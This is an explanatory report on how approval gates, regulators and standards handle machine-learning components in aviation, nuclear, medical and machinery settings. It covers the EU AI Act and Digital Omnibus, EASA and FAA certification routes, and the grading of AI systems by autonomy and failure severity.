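# Approval Gates for AI in Safety-Critical Industries: How They Are Designed and Enforced

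## What an approval gate is and why machine learning strains it

An approval gate is a point in a project beyond which work or use may not proceed until a named party approves it on stated evidence. Industries whose failures can kill people depend on such gates. The maker's word alone is not enough for an airline to carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, or for a utility to start a new reactor. Most of these gates were developed for machinery and, later, for software that engineers write line by line. They are poorly suited to the systems containing machine learning that now go through them, in which a program derives its behaviour from example data instead of written instructions.

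In road building, for example, the South Australian Department for Infrastructure and Transport's *PC-QA1B Quality Management Requirements* (2025) sets rules for contractors on major projects. Contractors may not normally cover up a piece of work, such as by pouring concrete over steel reinforcement, until the records show that it complies. This requirement is a guardrail, which is any rule, limit or procedure that keeps an activity within agreed bounds. Approval gates are one kind of guardrail. The gates in this specification are called hold points, stages at which the contractor must stop until the client releases the work.

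Other stages are witness points, where the contractor gives notice and the client chooses whether to attend. A witness point is close to a touchpoint, a planned contact between developer and reviewer that informs both but does not by itself stop the work. If the client doesn't respond, the contractor must wait at a hold point but can continue past a witness point once the notice period ends, at its own risk. If the client does comment, the contractor must deal with the comment before continuing, so a witness point can become a gate. The client may also audit the contractor's technical procedures without warning. Such an audit is an adherence check, which is an inspection, audit or measurement that tests whether a system and its operator still meet the conditions of approval.

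None of these terms has a standard meaning. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) warns its inspectors that licensees may use "operating rules", "technical specifications" or "safety management requirements" for the same sort of limit. Under one US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, the licensee's own representative releases a hold point, whereas in British nuclear practice the regulator does. Software vendors use "guardrail" for technical controls, which IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* sorts into controls on data, models, applications and infrastructure. Procedures from different industries are therefore better compared by who can stop the work than by the terms they use.

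### The five parts of a gate

A gate, whatever it is called, has a decision, a decider, evidence, a criterion and a consequence of failing. On the South Australian road, the decision is whether the contractor may start the next piece of work. The decider is the client or a delegate, and the project's quality plan must record the delegation. The evidence is the contractor's own inspection and any documents the contract requires, and the review period begins only when all of it has arrived. The criterion is whether the work conforms to the contract. If the work fails inspection, the client must explain why the hold point has not been released and what might allow its release. The contractor then gives new notice and the procedure starts again.

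A gate can be exact about some of these parts and loose about others. The US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, requires employers to carry out a safety review before they introduce highly hazardous chemicals into a new or significantly modified process. The criterion is detailed: equipment matches its design specifications, adequate procedures are in place, the employer has dealt with the recommendations of the hazard analysis, and every operator has finished training. But the rule identifies the decider only as "the employer". It doesn't name an officer or require independence at this step, and it doesn't specify what record would prove that a procedure is adequate. In a chemical plant, decades of common practice can fill such gaps. The developer of a novel AI component has much less practice to rely on, so whatever the gate leaves vague will cause a dispute late in the project, when delay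 is most expensive.

### Who takes part

Passing a gate does not shift responsibility. Under the South Australian terms, the contractor stays liable for a defect even if the client's inspector looked at the work and missed it. Safety law elsewhere applies the same principle to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, such as a reactor licensee, an aircraft manufacturer or an operator. ONR states that in Britain's nuclear industry the dutyholder is responsible for reducing risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the point at which the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

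A nuclear safety committee and an independent assessor also usually examine a proposal before it leaves the organisation. ONR's *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023) explains that the British licence requires every nuclear licensee to have such a committee and refer safety matters to it. At least one member who is independent of the licensee's operation must attend each meeting. The committee's role is advisory, and the licensee still takes any action. The independent assessor examines evidence that other people produced. Under ONR's guidance, an independent person has no line responsibility for the activity, no vested interest in it, and no earlier part in developing the idea. These criteria carry over easily to an AI project. Assessors may work for the dutyholder, provided that they can take a concern to the top of the organisation.

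The regulator is external to the licensee. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2021), it can consent to the start of an activity, freeze a document so that the licensee cannot change it without approval, direct the licensee to shut down an operation, or revoke the licence. The licensee writes the safety justification, and ONR's assessors judge it. ONR also advises prospective applicants, for a fee, before they apply. This advice is purely a touchpoint, since both sides learn from it but it involves no approval.

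### Rules that prescribe and rules that set goals

The dutyholder's freedom depends on how the regulator frames its rules. Prescriptive rules specify what to do, while goal-setting rules specify only what to achieve. Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate the difference with a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires a rail one metre high along the edge, whereas a goal-setting rule requires that people be kept from falling over it. The NRC's example is a parachute that must open above 5,000 feet, by whatever mechanism the skydiving company prefers. Unlike the goal-setting rule for the cliff, the parachute rule includes a number against which anyone can check the result.

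Penny and colleagues, who worked for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, had three main objections to prescriptive rules. First, a firm that carries out the required steps has met its legal duty, so if an accident still happens, the fault appears to lie with whoever wrote the rule. Second, the rules are based on past experience, so they may suit a novel design poorly or even make it more dangerous. Third, they reflect the best practice of the time they were written and may eventually prevent a firm from adopting better methods. The last two objections apply with some force to machine learning, where methods change quickly.

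Goal-setting has its own difficulties. The dutyholder must build a convincing argument that its chosen solution meets the goal, often in the form of a safety case, and the regulator must be able to judge that argument. It remains unsettled whether goal-setting is worth these difficulties. Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, examined whether evidence favours either approach and reached no definitive conclusion. Most regimes mix the two, for instance by attaching non-binding guidelines to a goal, according to the UK government's *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*. The British nuclear site licence, which has 36 conditions by the Institute for Government's count, leans towards goals. Aviation gives software developers a more definite path. American and European regulators both accept a single standard, DO-178C, as the means of showing that airborne software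 complies, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

Even goal-setting rules, which leave the method open, can be hard for machine learning to meet, because the goals themselves can presuppose ordinary software. The draft rules that Penny and colleagues describe, for British air traffic systems, had four assurance objectives. All evidence had to come from a known version of the software. The safety requirements had to be correct and sufficient. The software had to satisfy them. And developers had to trace every safety requirement into the design and the finished code, and show that nothing else in the software harmed safety. A trained model can meet the first objective as long as nobody retrains it after the tests, but the other three are much harder to meet.

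### What a trained model breaks

Aviation's engineering standards rest on the assumption that developers can specify a system's behaviour explicitly, trace it from requirement to implementation, and verify it with deterministic tests. The industry saw early that machine learning might not fit this assumption. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for compatibility with machine learning and, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, concluded that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own.

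The first difficulty is specification. Conventional assurance needs a description of correct behaviour for every input, because a failure is a departure from that description. Developers tend to choose machine learning for tasks where they cannot write one. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for ONR, gives the example of finding humans in an image. If engineers could state a deterministic rule for every possible picture, they could probably program it without AI. Instead, they write a broad requirement and assemble training examples meant to embody it. The examples become the real specification. Where they differ from what the designer intended, the model follows the examples, and no document records the difference. A reviewer at a gate may therefore approve a written requirement that the model received only as training examples.

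Machine learning also undermines traceability. In ordinary software, an engineer can identify the lines of code that meet a given requirement and check why any other line is there. A neural network's behaviour is held in numerical weights, often a very large number of them, and no readable link connects a particular weight to a particular requirement. This makes the network harder to both review and repair. A programmer who finds a fault in conventional code can usually correct it locally, then test the correction and check that the rest still works. To correct a model, developers change the data or the algorithm and typically train it again, which can alter its response to every input, including those it used to handle well. Adelard judges that predicting the effect of such a change is infeasible for all but the simplest models. Each fix therefore requires repeating all the tests, and evidence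 from an earlier gate may no longer apply to the model submitted at the next one.

That makes testing more important, but testing is also weaker than it looks. Engineers measure the thoroughness of software tests partly by structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests have run. For example, if a routine sounds an alarm only below 500 feet, a test at 400 feet runs only the alarm branch. The coverage report shows that the other branch hasn't run, so the engineer learns that a test is missing or that the code contains something nobody asked for. A typical neural network has no comparable branches. It passes every input through the same layers of simple arithmetic units, called neurons, and each input exercises all of them to some degree. One test case can therefore produce 100% coverage, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out. A network that looks for runways would reach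 full coverage after one photograph of a runway in clear weather, regardless of how many runways it later missed.

Testers also cannot try every possible input. A greyscale image of only 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256^784 values, or roughly 10^1,888. Adelard argues that testing a sample is unreliable too, because the output of an AI model is often a poorly behaved function of its input. The model can be right on two inputs and still give odd results somewhere between them, where no tester thought to look.

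Testing has limits for conventional software too. Penny and colleagues estimated that tests can convincingly support claims of a mean time before failure of up to about 10^5 hours, a little over eleven years of continuous running. For stronger claims they expected a second, independent argument, and analyzing the design is an obvious way to provide one. But design analysis provides little evidence about a trained model. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can show that the program executing the model will not crash, but it reveals little about whether the model's answers are right.

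Trained models do not behave at random. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that a model responds consistently to similar inputs, in line with its training data. Adelard is more pessimistic about how smoothly models behave, but agrees that their failures are in principle systematic. It recommends treating these failures as random because nobody can work out in advance which inputs will cause them. An approval gate can still require strong evidence about such a component, and much existing good practice, such as strict version control, still applies. However, approvers cannot accept the old forms of evidence on the assumption that they still mean the same thing.

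### How far AI has come in safety-related work

Aviation regulators have so far kept trained models out of the functions whose failure would be worst. One early project in the United States is an advisory tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. It uses a small neural network in place of a slower conventional algorithm, and the pilot can ignore its advice. The function is rated at design assurance level D, the second lowest of five levels, and Collins and the US Federal Aviation Administration agreed on a way to show that it complies. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency will at first accept no machine-learning component at the two highest levels.

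Medicine and road transport have gone further. Hospitals use AI to help read scans, and driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

The nuclear industry has adopted AI least in its safety functions. Most of the uses that Adelard listed in March 2026, including image inspection, clean-up robots and predicting maintenance needs, are proposals. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes models already used outside the control room for materials research, reactor core design and maintenance planning, and staff who use chatbots to analyse data and draft technical reports. Little of this everyday use is well documented. Verma and Williams worry that it could affect plants indirectly, by gradually making staff less rigorous and less attentive to detail.

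## Finding which existing rules already apply

Aircraft equipment, medical devices and reactor systems need approval whether or not they contain AI. A developer who begins by inventing an approval process for AI will repeat much of what the product must go through anyway, and may end up with two groups of reviewers who disagree about the same hazard. A better way to begin has four steps:

1. List every approval the product already needs, and who grants it.
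2. Write down each concern that the AI raises, and match it to an existing requirement.
3. Mark the gaps, where no requirement fits or where a trained model could meet the requirement without being any safer.
4. Write new requirements for those gaps and nothing else.

The developer first needs to state clearly what the system is for. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggested that, before discussing a detailed approval route, regulators ask applicants to describe the intended function, the operating limits, the human's role, the data sources, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring the system in service.

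Gaps are easy to miss when an existing requirement addresses the right subject. For example, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires developers to measure structural coverage at the higher design assurance levels. A hasty reviewer would therefore mark test thoroughness as addressed, even though a single test can give a neural network full coverage.

The table below applies the steps to a neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, at design assurance level D. Besides DO-178C, the equipment falls under ARP4754B, which covers aircraft system development, and ARP4761A, which covers safety assessment. Several entries refer to the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which the developer has gathered evidence. The mapping is illustrative, but Bezzecchi and colleagues identify most of the same gaps in the current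 standards.

| Concern | Existing requirement | Gap to fill |
|---|---|---|
| Bad advice could endanger the flight | Safety assessment under ARP4761A | The method still works, but assessors need a measured error rate for the model |
| The program that runs the model has a bug | DO-178C | None |
| Someone installs the wrong version | Configuration control under DO-178C | Put the training data and training settings under the same control |
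| Nobody can specify the right advice for every input | Requirements under ARP4754B | State the operational design domain and write requirements for the training data |
| Tests miss inputs on which the model is wrong | Tests against each requirement under DO-178C | Test on separate data from across the operational design domain, against a set accuracy |
| The installed model behaves differently from the trained one | None specific to trained models | Run both on the same inputs and compare the results |
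| The pilot trusts the advice too much | Cockpit design and crew training rules | Tell pilots in which conditions the advice is unreliable |

None of the rows requires a new approval. Most do require additions, which become part of the evidence for the approval the equipment already needed.

### How the EU AI Act reaches a product

In Europe, existing rules now include the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. It is a horizontal law, which covers AI across industries, whereas sector law covers one kind of product. Its strictest duties fall on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. In that assessment, an outside body checks that the product meets legal requirements before anyone sells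 or uses it. Annex III separately lists uses that are high-risk even if the system doesn't meet those conditions, including safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity.

Annex I has two parts, and the AI Act applies very differently to each. For products under Section A, such as medical devices and lifts, the Act applies directly alongside the sector's own law. The manufacturer follows the conformity assessment that sector law prescribes. As part of that assessment, the assessor also checks the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

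Section B includes civil aviation, cars and railways. For these sectors, the Act places almost no direct duties on manufacturers. Instead, it amends each sector's own law to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules for that sector. Article 108, for example, amends the EU's basic aviation regulation in this way. The obligations of a cockpit equipment maker will therefore appear in aviation rules rather than in the AI Act. The Commission and EASA will decide what form those obligations take, and the phrase "take into account" gives them considerable discretion.

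In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Article 108, however, has applied since 27 July 2026, so the duty on aviation's rule-makers is already in force. The Omnibus also extended that duty to seven more articles of the basic aviation regulation.

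A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Retraining a machine learning system can change its response to every input while the product looks the same from outside, so a manufacturer that relies on this exemption should agree early with its assessor on which kinds of retraining would end it.

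The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The developer therefore has to analyse the consequences of failure before it can know which laws apply, even if it markets the product as an "assistant".

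### What changed for machinery and medical devices

Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, which puts it in the same position as aviation. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. The move was a late change to the Commission's original proposal, which would have amended only the AI Act and the aviation regulation, according to its title as recorded in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Industrial AI was exempted after sustained pressure from Germany, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026).

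Medical devices stayed in Section A, so their makers must satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, had lobbied for a single route through the device rules, and this may still happen. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework. A developer planning a device today should assume that both sets of rules apply and keep its evidence in a form that would work for either.

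To avoid doing the same work twice, Section A manufacturers can build the AI Act's risk and quality management into the systems they already run for their sector. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where sector law gives equivalent protection and which of the AI Act's duties can therefore be limited. This is the same mapping described at the start of this section. The results are due only a year before the duties take effect, so a cautious manufacturer will have done its own mapping by then.

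In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real. In her view, the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus allowed more time without correcting this. That fairly describes what happened to medical devices, whose makers got a delay and a promise. It fits machinery less well, because the law now applies to those products by a different route.

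### EASA writes the rules first

EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out a four-part rulemaking task in response to Article 108. The agency will write a general framework for trustworthy AI, then general guidance on how to comply with it. It will then adapt the rules for each aviation domain that Article 108 covers, and finally those for other domains such as aerodromes. The list of texts to amend has seventeen entries, covering areas including aircraft design and maintenance, air traffic control, drones and crew licensing.

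EASA published the general framework first, on 10 November 2025, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. This draft set of detailed specifications responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the draft covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data, and that the public had three months to comment. The draft is limited to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, which are EASA's lower levels of AI.

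A second proposal, due in 2026, is supposed to incorporate this framework into the rules for each domain. It appears to be late. EASA's summary of its AI work for the September 2026 conference lists NPA 2025-07 and a new draft of its technical guidance from June, but no second proposal. That same week, Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as still moving toward domain-specific requirements. Applicants can therefore read what EASA expects in general, but not yet how those expectations will change the rules for, say, an air traffic control display.

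In the meantime, EASA handles applications one at a time. It sets requirements for each project in documents called special conditions and certification review items, drawing their content from its published guidance. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, expected the first approvals through this process by the end of 2025.

### The FAA starts from a product

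The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works in the opposite order. It began examining machine learning in about 2021, held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023, and published a roadmap in 2024 that contains no detailed certification rules. Applicants are to use existing safety processes except where these are clearly inadequate, and the FAA fills the gaps project by project through issue papers. An issue paper records a question that the ordinary rules don't cover, the positions of the FAA and the applicant, and the solution they reach. The FAA has long used issue papers for other unusual technology.

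The clearest example is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, the altitude adviser in the table above. Collins and the FAA chose a low-criticality function so they could work out what evidence a neural network needs without putting flights at much risk.

Collins first submitted a white paper in three parts. One described the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. Another covered the training data, how Collins had collected and selected them, and how it had trained the network, including the tools and settings. The last gave test results to show that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA examined the paper within its existing certification framework and agreed with Collins on a method of compliance, which is a way to show that the equipment satisfies the airworthiness rules. It then recorded the method in an approved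 issue paper, which covers the network under several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of aircraft equipment. Although the network was a small part of a larger software system, it had to meet the full rigour of its assigned level.

The case shows that a neural network can pass an existing gate without new law, but it is weaker evidence about harder cases. At level D, DO-178C requires neither structural coverage nor tracing requirements down to the code, so Collins avoided two of the demands that are hardest to meet with a neural network. Collins could presumably also compare the network's output for any input with the correct answer from the conventional algorithm it replaced. A developer whose network detects runways in camera images has no such reference. The published account is also partly Collins's own, since one of its three authors works there.

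Another weakness of issue papers as a way of making policy is that each one settles questions for a single project, and other companies may never see the reasoning. Bezzecchi and colleagues ask both regulators to publish more detailed papers for common uses of AI, so that applicants know what to expect. EASA's method gives everyone the same text to plan from, but the agency risks writing general rules before it has much experience with real products. The FAA gets that experience first, but its method leaves applicants with more of the uncertainty.

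The FAA and EASA have more in common than their methods suggest. Both limit their first approvals to models that stop learning before they enter service, and both start with less critical functions. The FAA was also in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, alongside Boeing, Thales and Amazon, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. But an aircraft part usually needs approval in both the US and Europe. If the agencies want different evidence, the manufacturer pays for two sets of it, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost could keep some useful systems off aircraft. They advise building the machine-learning component, meaning the trained model and the processing of its inputs and outputs, as a separate module that can meet whichever agency's requirement is stricter on each point.

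### The joint standard and the objections to it

Aviation has solved this problem before by writing one standard, DO-178C, that both regulators accept. A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE is trying to do the same for machine learning. Its standard, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will describe how to develop a machine-learning component from data collection to installation.

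The standard is behind schedule. Bezzecchi and colleagues gave mid-2026 as the date of first release, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026 and a committee meeting on 7 December. Reports with supporting information and worked examples are due in mid-2027, so early users will have to work without them. The first edition will cover only design assurance levels C and D, because the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for the two highest levels.

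EASA objects mainly to the timing. It needs the standard to support the rules it is writing under Article 108, and the latest delay suggests its concern was justified. EASA also insists that the standard continue to cover air traffic management as well as aircraft, address the whole development of the component, and reflect a wide range of industry practice.

The FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model installed in the aircraft. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of that model and then show that the installed system meets them. These properties include how closely the model's output matches the expected output, how much the output shifts when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover the full range of valid inputs.

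This objection has some merit. For ordinary software, a disciplined process is good evidence because each step leaves something that a reviewer can check against the step before. But a team can follow every rule for collecting data and training a network and still produce a poor one, and reading the weights won't reveal it. Measurements, however, describe the model's behaviour only on the inputs that someone tried, so Adelard's warning about odd results between tested inputs fully applies to them. A developer who needs both approvals should plan to supply process records and measurements, whichever way the committee settles the argument.

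### Nuclear regulators rely on the rules they have

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has concluded that it needs no separate regime for AI. In a policy paper for ministers, ONR (2024) explained that its framework is technology-neutral, so AI is subject to the same principles as any other technology. Research that ONR commissioned in 2021 found this approach fundamentally sound but suggested some improvements. ONR expects dutyholders to apply familiar nuclear concepts to AI, such as defence in depth (several layers of protection) and using an independent system alongside the AI. At the time of the paper, no British civil nuclear site used AI for a critical safety or security function.

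ONR has since tried its framework on two possible uses of AI. *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes the project, in which regulators, four nuclear companies and outside experts discussed the proposals. Both used supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, to interpret and classify images. The participants found no fundamental reason why either proposal would be incompatible with existing regulation, and ONR took this as confirmation that goal-setting rules can accommodate AI.

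The finding is encouraging but narrow. ONR was judging its own framework, on two concepts of the same technical kind, and nobody applied for permission to use either. ONR states that the report is not a formal regulatory position and that a separate team would assess any real application. The result is also unsurprising for a goal-setting framework. A rule that requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable applies to a neural network as readily as to a valve, so there will nearly always be an existing requirement that fits. However, ONR acknowledges that there may be no recognised consensus on how to provide assurance for AI, which leaves the dutyholder with a clear duty but no settled way to show that it has met it. In a goal-setting regime, the fourth step therefore consists mostly of agreeing evidence with the regulator in advance.

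ONR also published common principles with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2024. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* advises developers to build on existing nuclear safety and security engineering, consider how people and organisations will work with the AI system, and manage the system throughout its life. The principles are general, and the regulators do not recognise one another's approvals under them, so a supplier with British approval would still need separate approval in the US or Canada. However, a developer can use the principles to prepare one set of answers to the questions all three regulators are likely to ask.

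### What general AI frameworks add

Many companies already use a general AI framework. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary and groups its recommendations under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, specifies a management system for AI, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and continual improvement. An outside auditor can certify that a company complies with it.

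These frameworks are most useful in the second step of the procedure, when the developer lists concerns. They prompt engineers who have spent their careers on mechanical failure to consider problems they might otherwise miss, such as biased data, a supplier that changes its model without notice, or a person who gradually stops checking the machine's output. They also help with suppliers. For example, a reactor operator that buys a model from a software company with no history in safety work can require certification to ISO/IEC 42001 as a minimum.

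They can't replace a sector approval. Neither contains a tolerable failure rate for an aircraft function or a test of whether a reactor's protection is adequate, and neither gives anyone the power to stop the work. A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI, so a company could hold one while its altitude network gave bad advice for heavily loaded aircraft. In EU law, a manufacturer can gain a presumption that it complies with the AI Act by following harmonised standards or common specifications. An international standard does not become either of these just by being well known. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. The Commission adopts common specifications itself.

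### One AI law or many sector rules

The argument over machinery and medical devices raises the more general question of whether a single AI law or each sector's own rules should govern AI in hazardous products.

Supporters of a single law can point out that many dangers, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack, can affect a forklift as well as a scanner. Lawmakers wrote most product laws without these dangers in mind. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI should trigger the emergency brake but fails to recognise a person. The driver gets no explanation, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The AI Act's record-keeping requirements address this kind of case. Ståhl and Romani, both of the European Trade Union Confederation,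 object that the requirements for machinery are now unsettled until the Commission writes equivalent ones, and that voluntary standards cannot substitute for them because they create no legal protection.

Workers have lost less protection to this limbo than it might seem, because under the postponed timetable the AI Act's own requirements would not have applied to machinery before 2 August 2028 either. If the Commission meets its deadline, workers will get the protection on the same day through sector rules instead. If it is late, as EASA appears to be with its second proposal, machinery will go without requirements that would otherwise have taken effect automatically. This is the main drawback of the sector route, since a horizontal law applies on its date whether or not anyone has finished the detailed rules.

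The best argument for sector rules is that safety depends on the setting, which the sector's regulator knows. The same image classifier might be harmless in a warehouse inventory system and lethal in a cockpit. A sector regulator can also assess the AI together with everything around it, including the pilot, the backup instruments and the maintenance schedule, and reach one decision. Two parallel assessments cost more and can conflict. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) puts the saving from a single assessment at up to €600,000 in the first year for a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association that campaigned for the change, so the figure is better read as an upper bound than as an average.

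The choice should depend on how strong the sector's existing gate is. Aviation and nuclear power have expert regulators that examine a design or safety case before use and can refuse it. A second AI approval there would add cost and make it less clear who is responsible, and the Collins case shows that such a regulator can start work without any AI law. A horizontal law still helps these sectors by giving their regulators a list of concerns to cover and a deadline. Machinery has no single authority that approves each design, as EASA does for aircraft, so its workers depend more on the written requirements and a missed deadline would hurt them more.

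## Deciding how much scrutiny a system needs

Regulators grade a system before they plan its approval, because a neural network that suggests a cruising altitude needs less scrutiny than one that lands the aircraft. The grade determines how many gates the project has and how much evidence developers must provide at each one. In aviation, for example, DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at design assurance level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

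Britain's nuclear industry has no settled way of grading AI. The closest is Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a set of proposals to ONR that covers AI in the systems that measure and control a plant. Adelard and EASA both consider how much the AI may do on its own and how much harm its failure could cause. They differ over how much credit a developer gets for putting a conventional safety system around the AI, and for some systems that difference determines whether approval is possible. The AI Act's high-risk class determines which legal duties apply, and it does not replace either grade.

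### Autonomy and consequence in the nuclear proposal

Adelard starts from the common principles of the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators, which classify AI by its autonomy and the significance of its failures. Adelard's table divides autonomy into four levels. Informative systems present information and advisory systems make recommendations, but neither acts on the plant, so Adelard rates both as low risk. It rates systems with limited control, which act within restrictions, as medium risk and fully autonomous systems as high risk. These ratings are relative, and Adelard warns that even an informative or advisory system could pose a high risk if it might mislead operators about a critical decision. It recommends that the industry try out methods on systems with no more than limited control before attempting full autonomy.

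The other table crosses the effect of a failure on the plant's safety functions with the chance that anyone would notice the failure:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact (safety-related) | Significant impact (safety-critical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable failures | Low | Low | Medium |
| Undetectable failures | Low | Medium | High |

A failure counts as detectable if conventional monitors and guards would easily catch it, or if it would be obvious to a person. It counts as undetectable if finding it would take in-depth analysis, or if the output is plausible but wrong. For example, if a model that inspects images of welds crashes, the inspector knows at once, but if it passes a cracked weld, the result looks the same as it would for a sound one, and nobody may find out until the weld leaks. Adelard therefore does not let a developer assume that an operator will notice a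 failure and step in.

The table leaves out how often the AI fails, even though engineers usually think of risk as severity combined with likelihood. Adelard's reason is that nobody can estimate the failure rate well. A model may fail on an input unlike anything in its training data. To estimate how often this will happen, an assessor would need to know how often the plant will produce such inputs and what the model will do with them. The estimate would also change whenever the developer retrained the model on new operating data. Aviation has long taken the same approach to ordinary software. The severity of a failure determines the design assurance level, and meeting that level does not justify claiming a particular failure rate.

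Because the grade leaves out error rates, a model that errs every hour gets the same grade as one that errs every ten years. Frequent errors can matter even in a system with no safety function. Adelard notes that repeated failures or false alarms may put stress on operators and other plant systems, and so increase risk indirectly. The evidence therefore still has to include error rates.

The two tables can also give the same system different ratings, and Adelard sets no rule for combining them. Taking the higher rating is the cautious choice, and it prevents a developer from relying on whichever table gives the lower one.

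### Four categories of deployment

Adelard also sorts possible uses into four categories, so the industry can start with simple, less critical systems. In the lowest category, AI poses minimal safety risk because it performs no safety function and cannot interfere with one. An example is a model that predicts when a part will need replacing.

The next category covers safety-related AI that the surrounding system can keep within acceptable bounds. Adelard's example is an AI function that trips the plant (shuts it down automatically), with a conventional system or an operator as backup. The AI still needs some assurance of its own because every false trip causes an outage.

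Other safety-related AI is hard to bound because no conventional equipment can fully check its behaviour. Adelard would tolerate such AI where the consequences of failure are low enough, for instance because the plant can fall back on a safe state. It describes an autonomous system in which a deep neural network makes the decisions and a simpler, understandable model, such as a decision tree, checks them for safety and can veto them.

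The last category is constrained safety-critical use. An AI failure here would significantly affect safety functions, so the dutyholder has to justify the risk, show that using AI is consistent with ALARP, and accept restrictions such as effective human supervision. Adelard gives no example, but an AI trip function with no backup would belong in this category. Adelard also acknowledges that the restrictions might be strict enough to remove any advantage AI has over conventional equipment.

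These categories describe where AI might be used. Adelard does not want discrete levels for how hard the AI is to assure, because the difficulty depends on how well people can understand and test the particular model, and research may soon make a hard problem easier. A small decision tree and a large neural network could do the same job and fall in the same category, but the evidence for the network would be much harder to produce, so a project plan that allots time by category alone will misjudge the time needed.

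### EASA's two scales

EASA grades authority and severity separately. In its paper for the 2026 Asia-Pacific conference, EASA lists four levels of authority. At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it works with a person as a team, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

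The second issue of EASA's concept paper, its 2024 guidance for applicants, divides these further. A Level 1A system augments what a person can do, and a Level 1B system helps the person choose a decision or action. At both levels, the person still makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can select and perform actions automatically, but the user oversees it throughout, can override it at any time and remains accountable. EASA separates Level 2 into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). In collaboration, according to its later draft, the human and the machine share a goal. A Level 3 system has full authority, either with a person safeguarding it remotely (3A) or nobody supervising (3B). EASA acknowledges that this last step raises new questions about who is accountable.

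The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, would allow nothing above Level 1. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that humans must remain the sole decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings. This objection is strongest where a pilot would have little time to override the system. But it depends on the assumption that a pilot who only receives advice really makes the decision, which is not always true.

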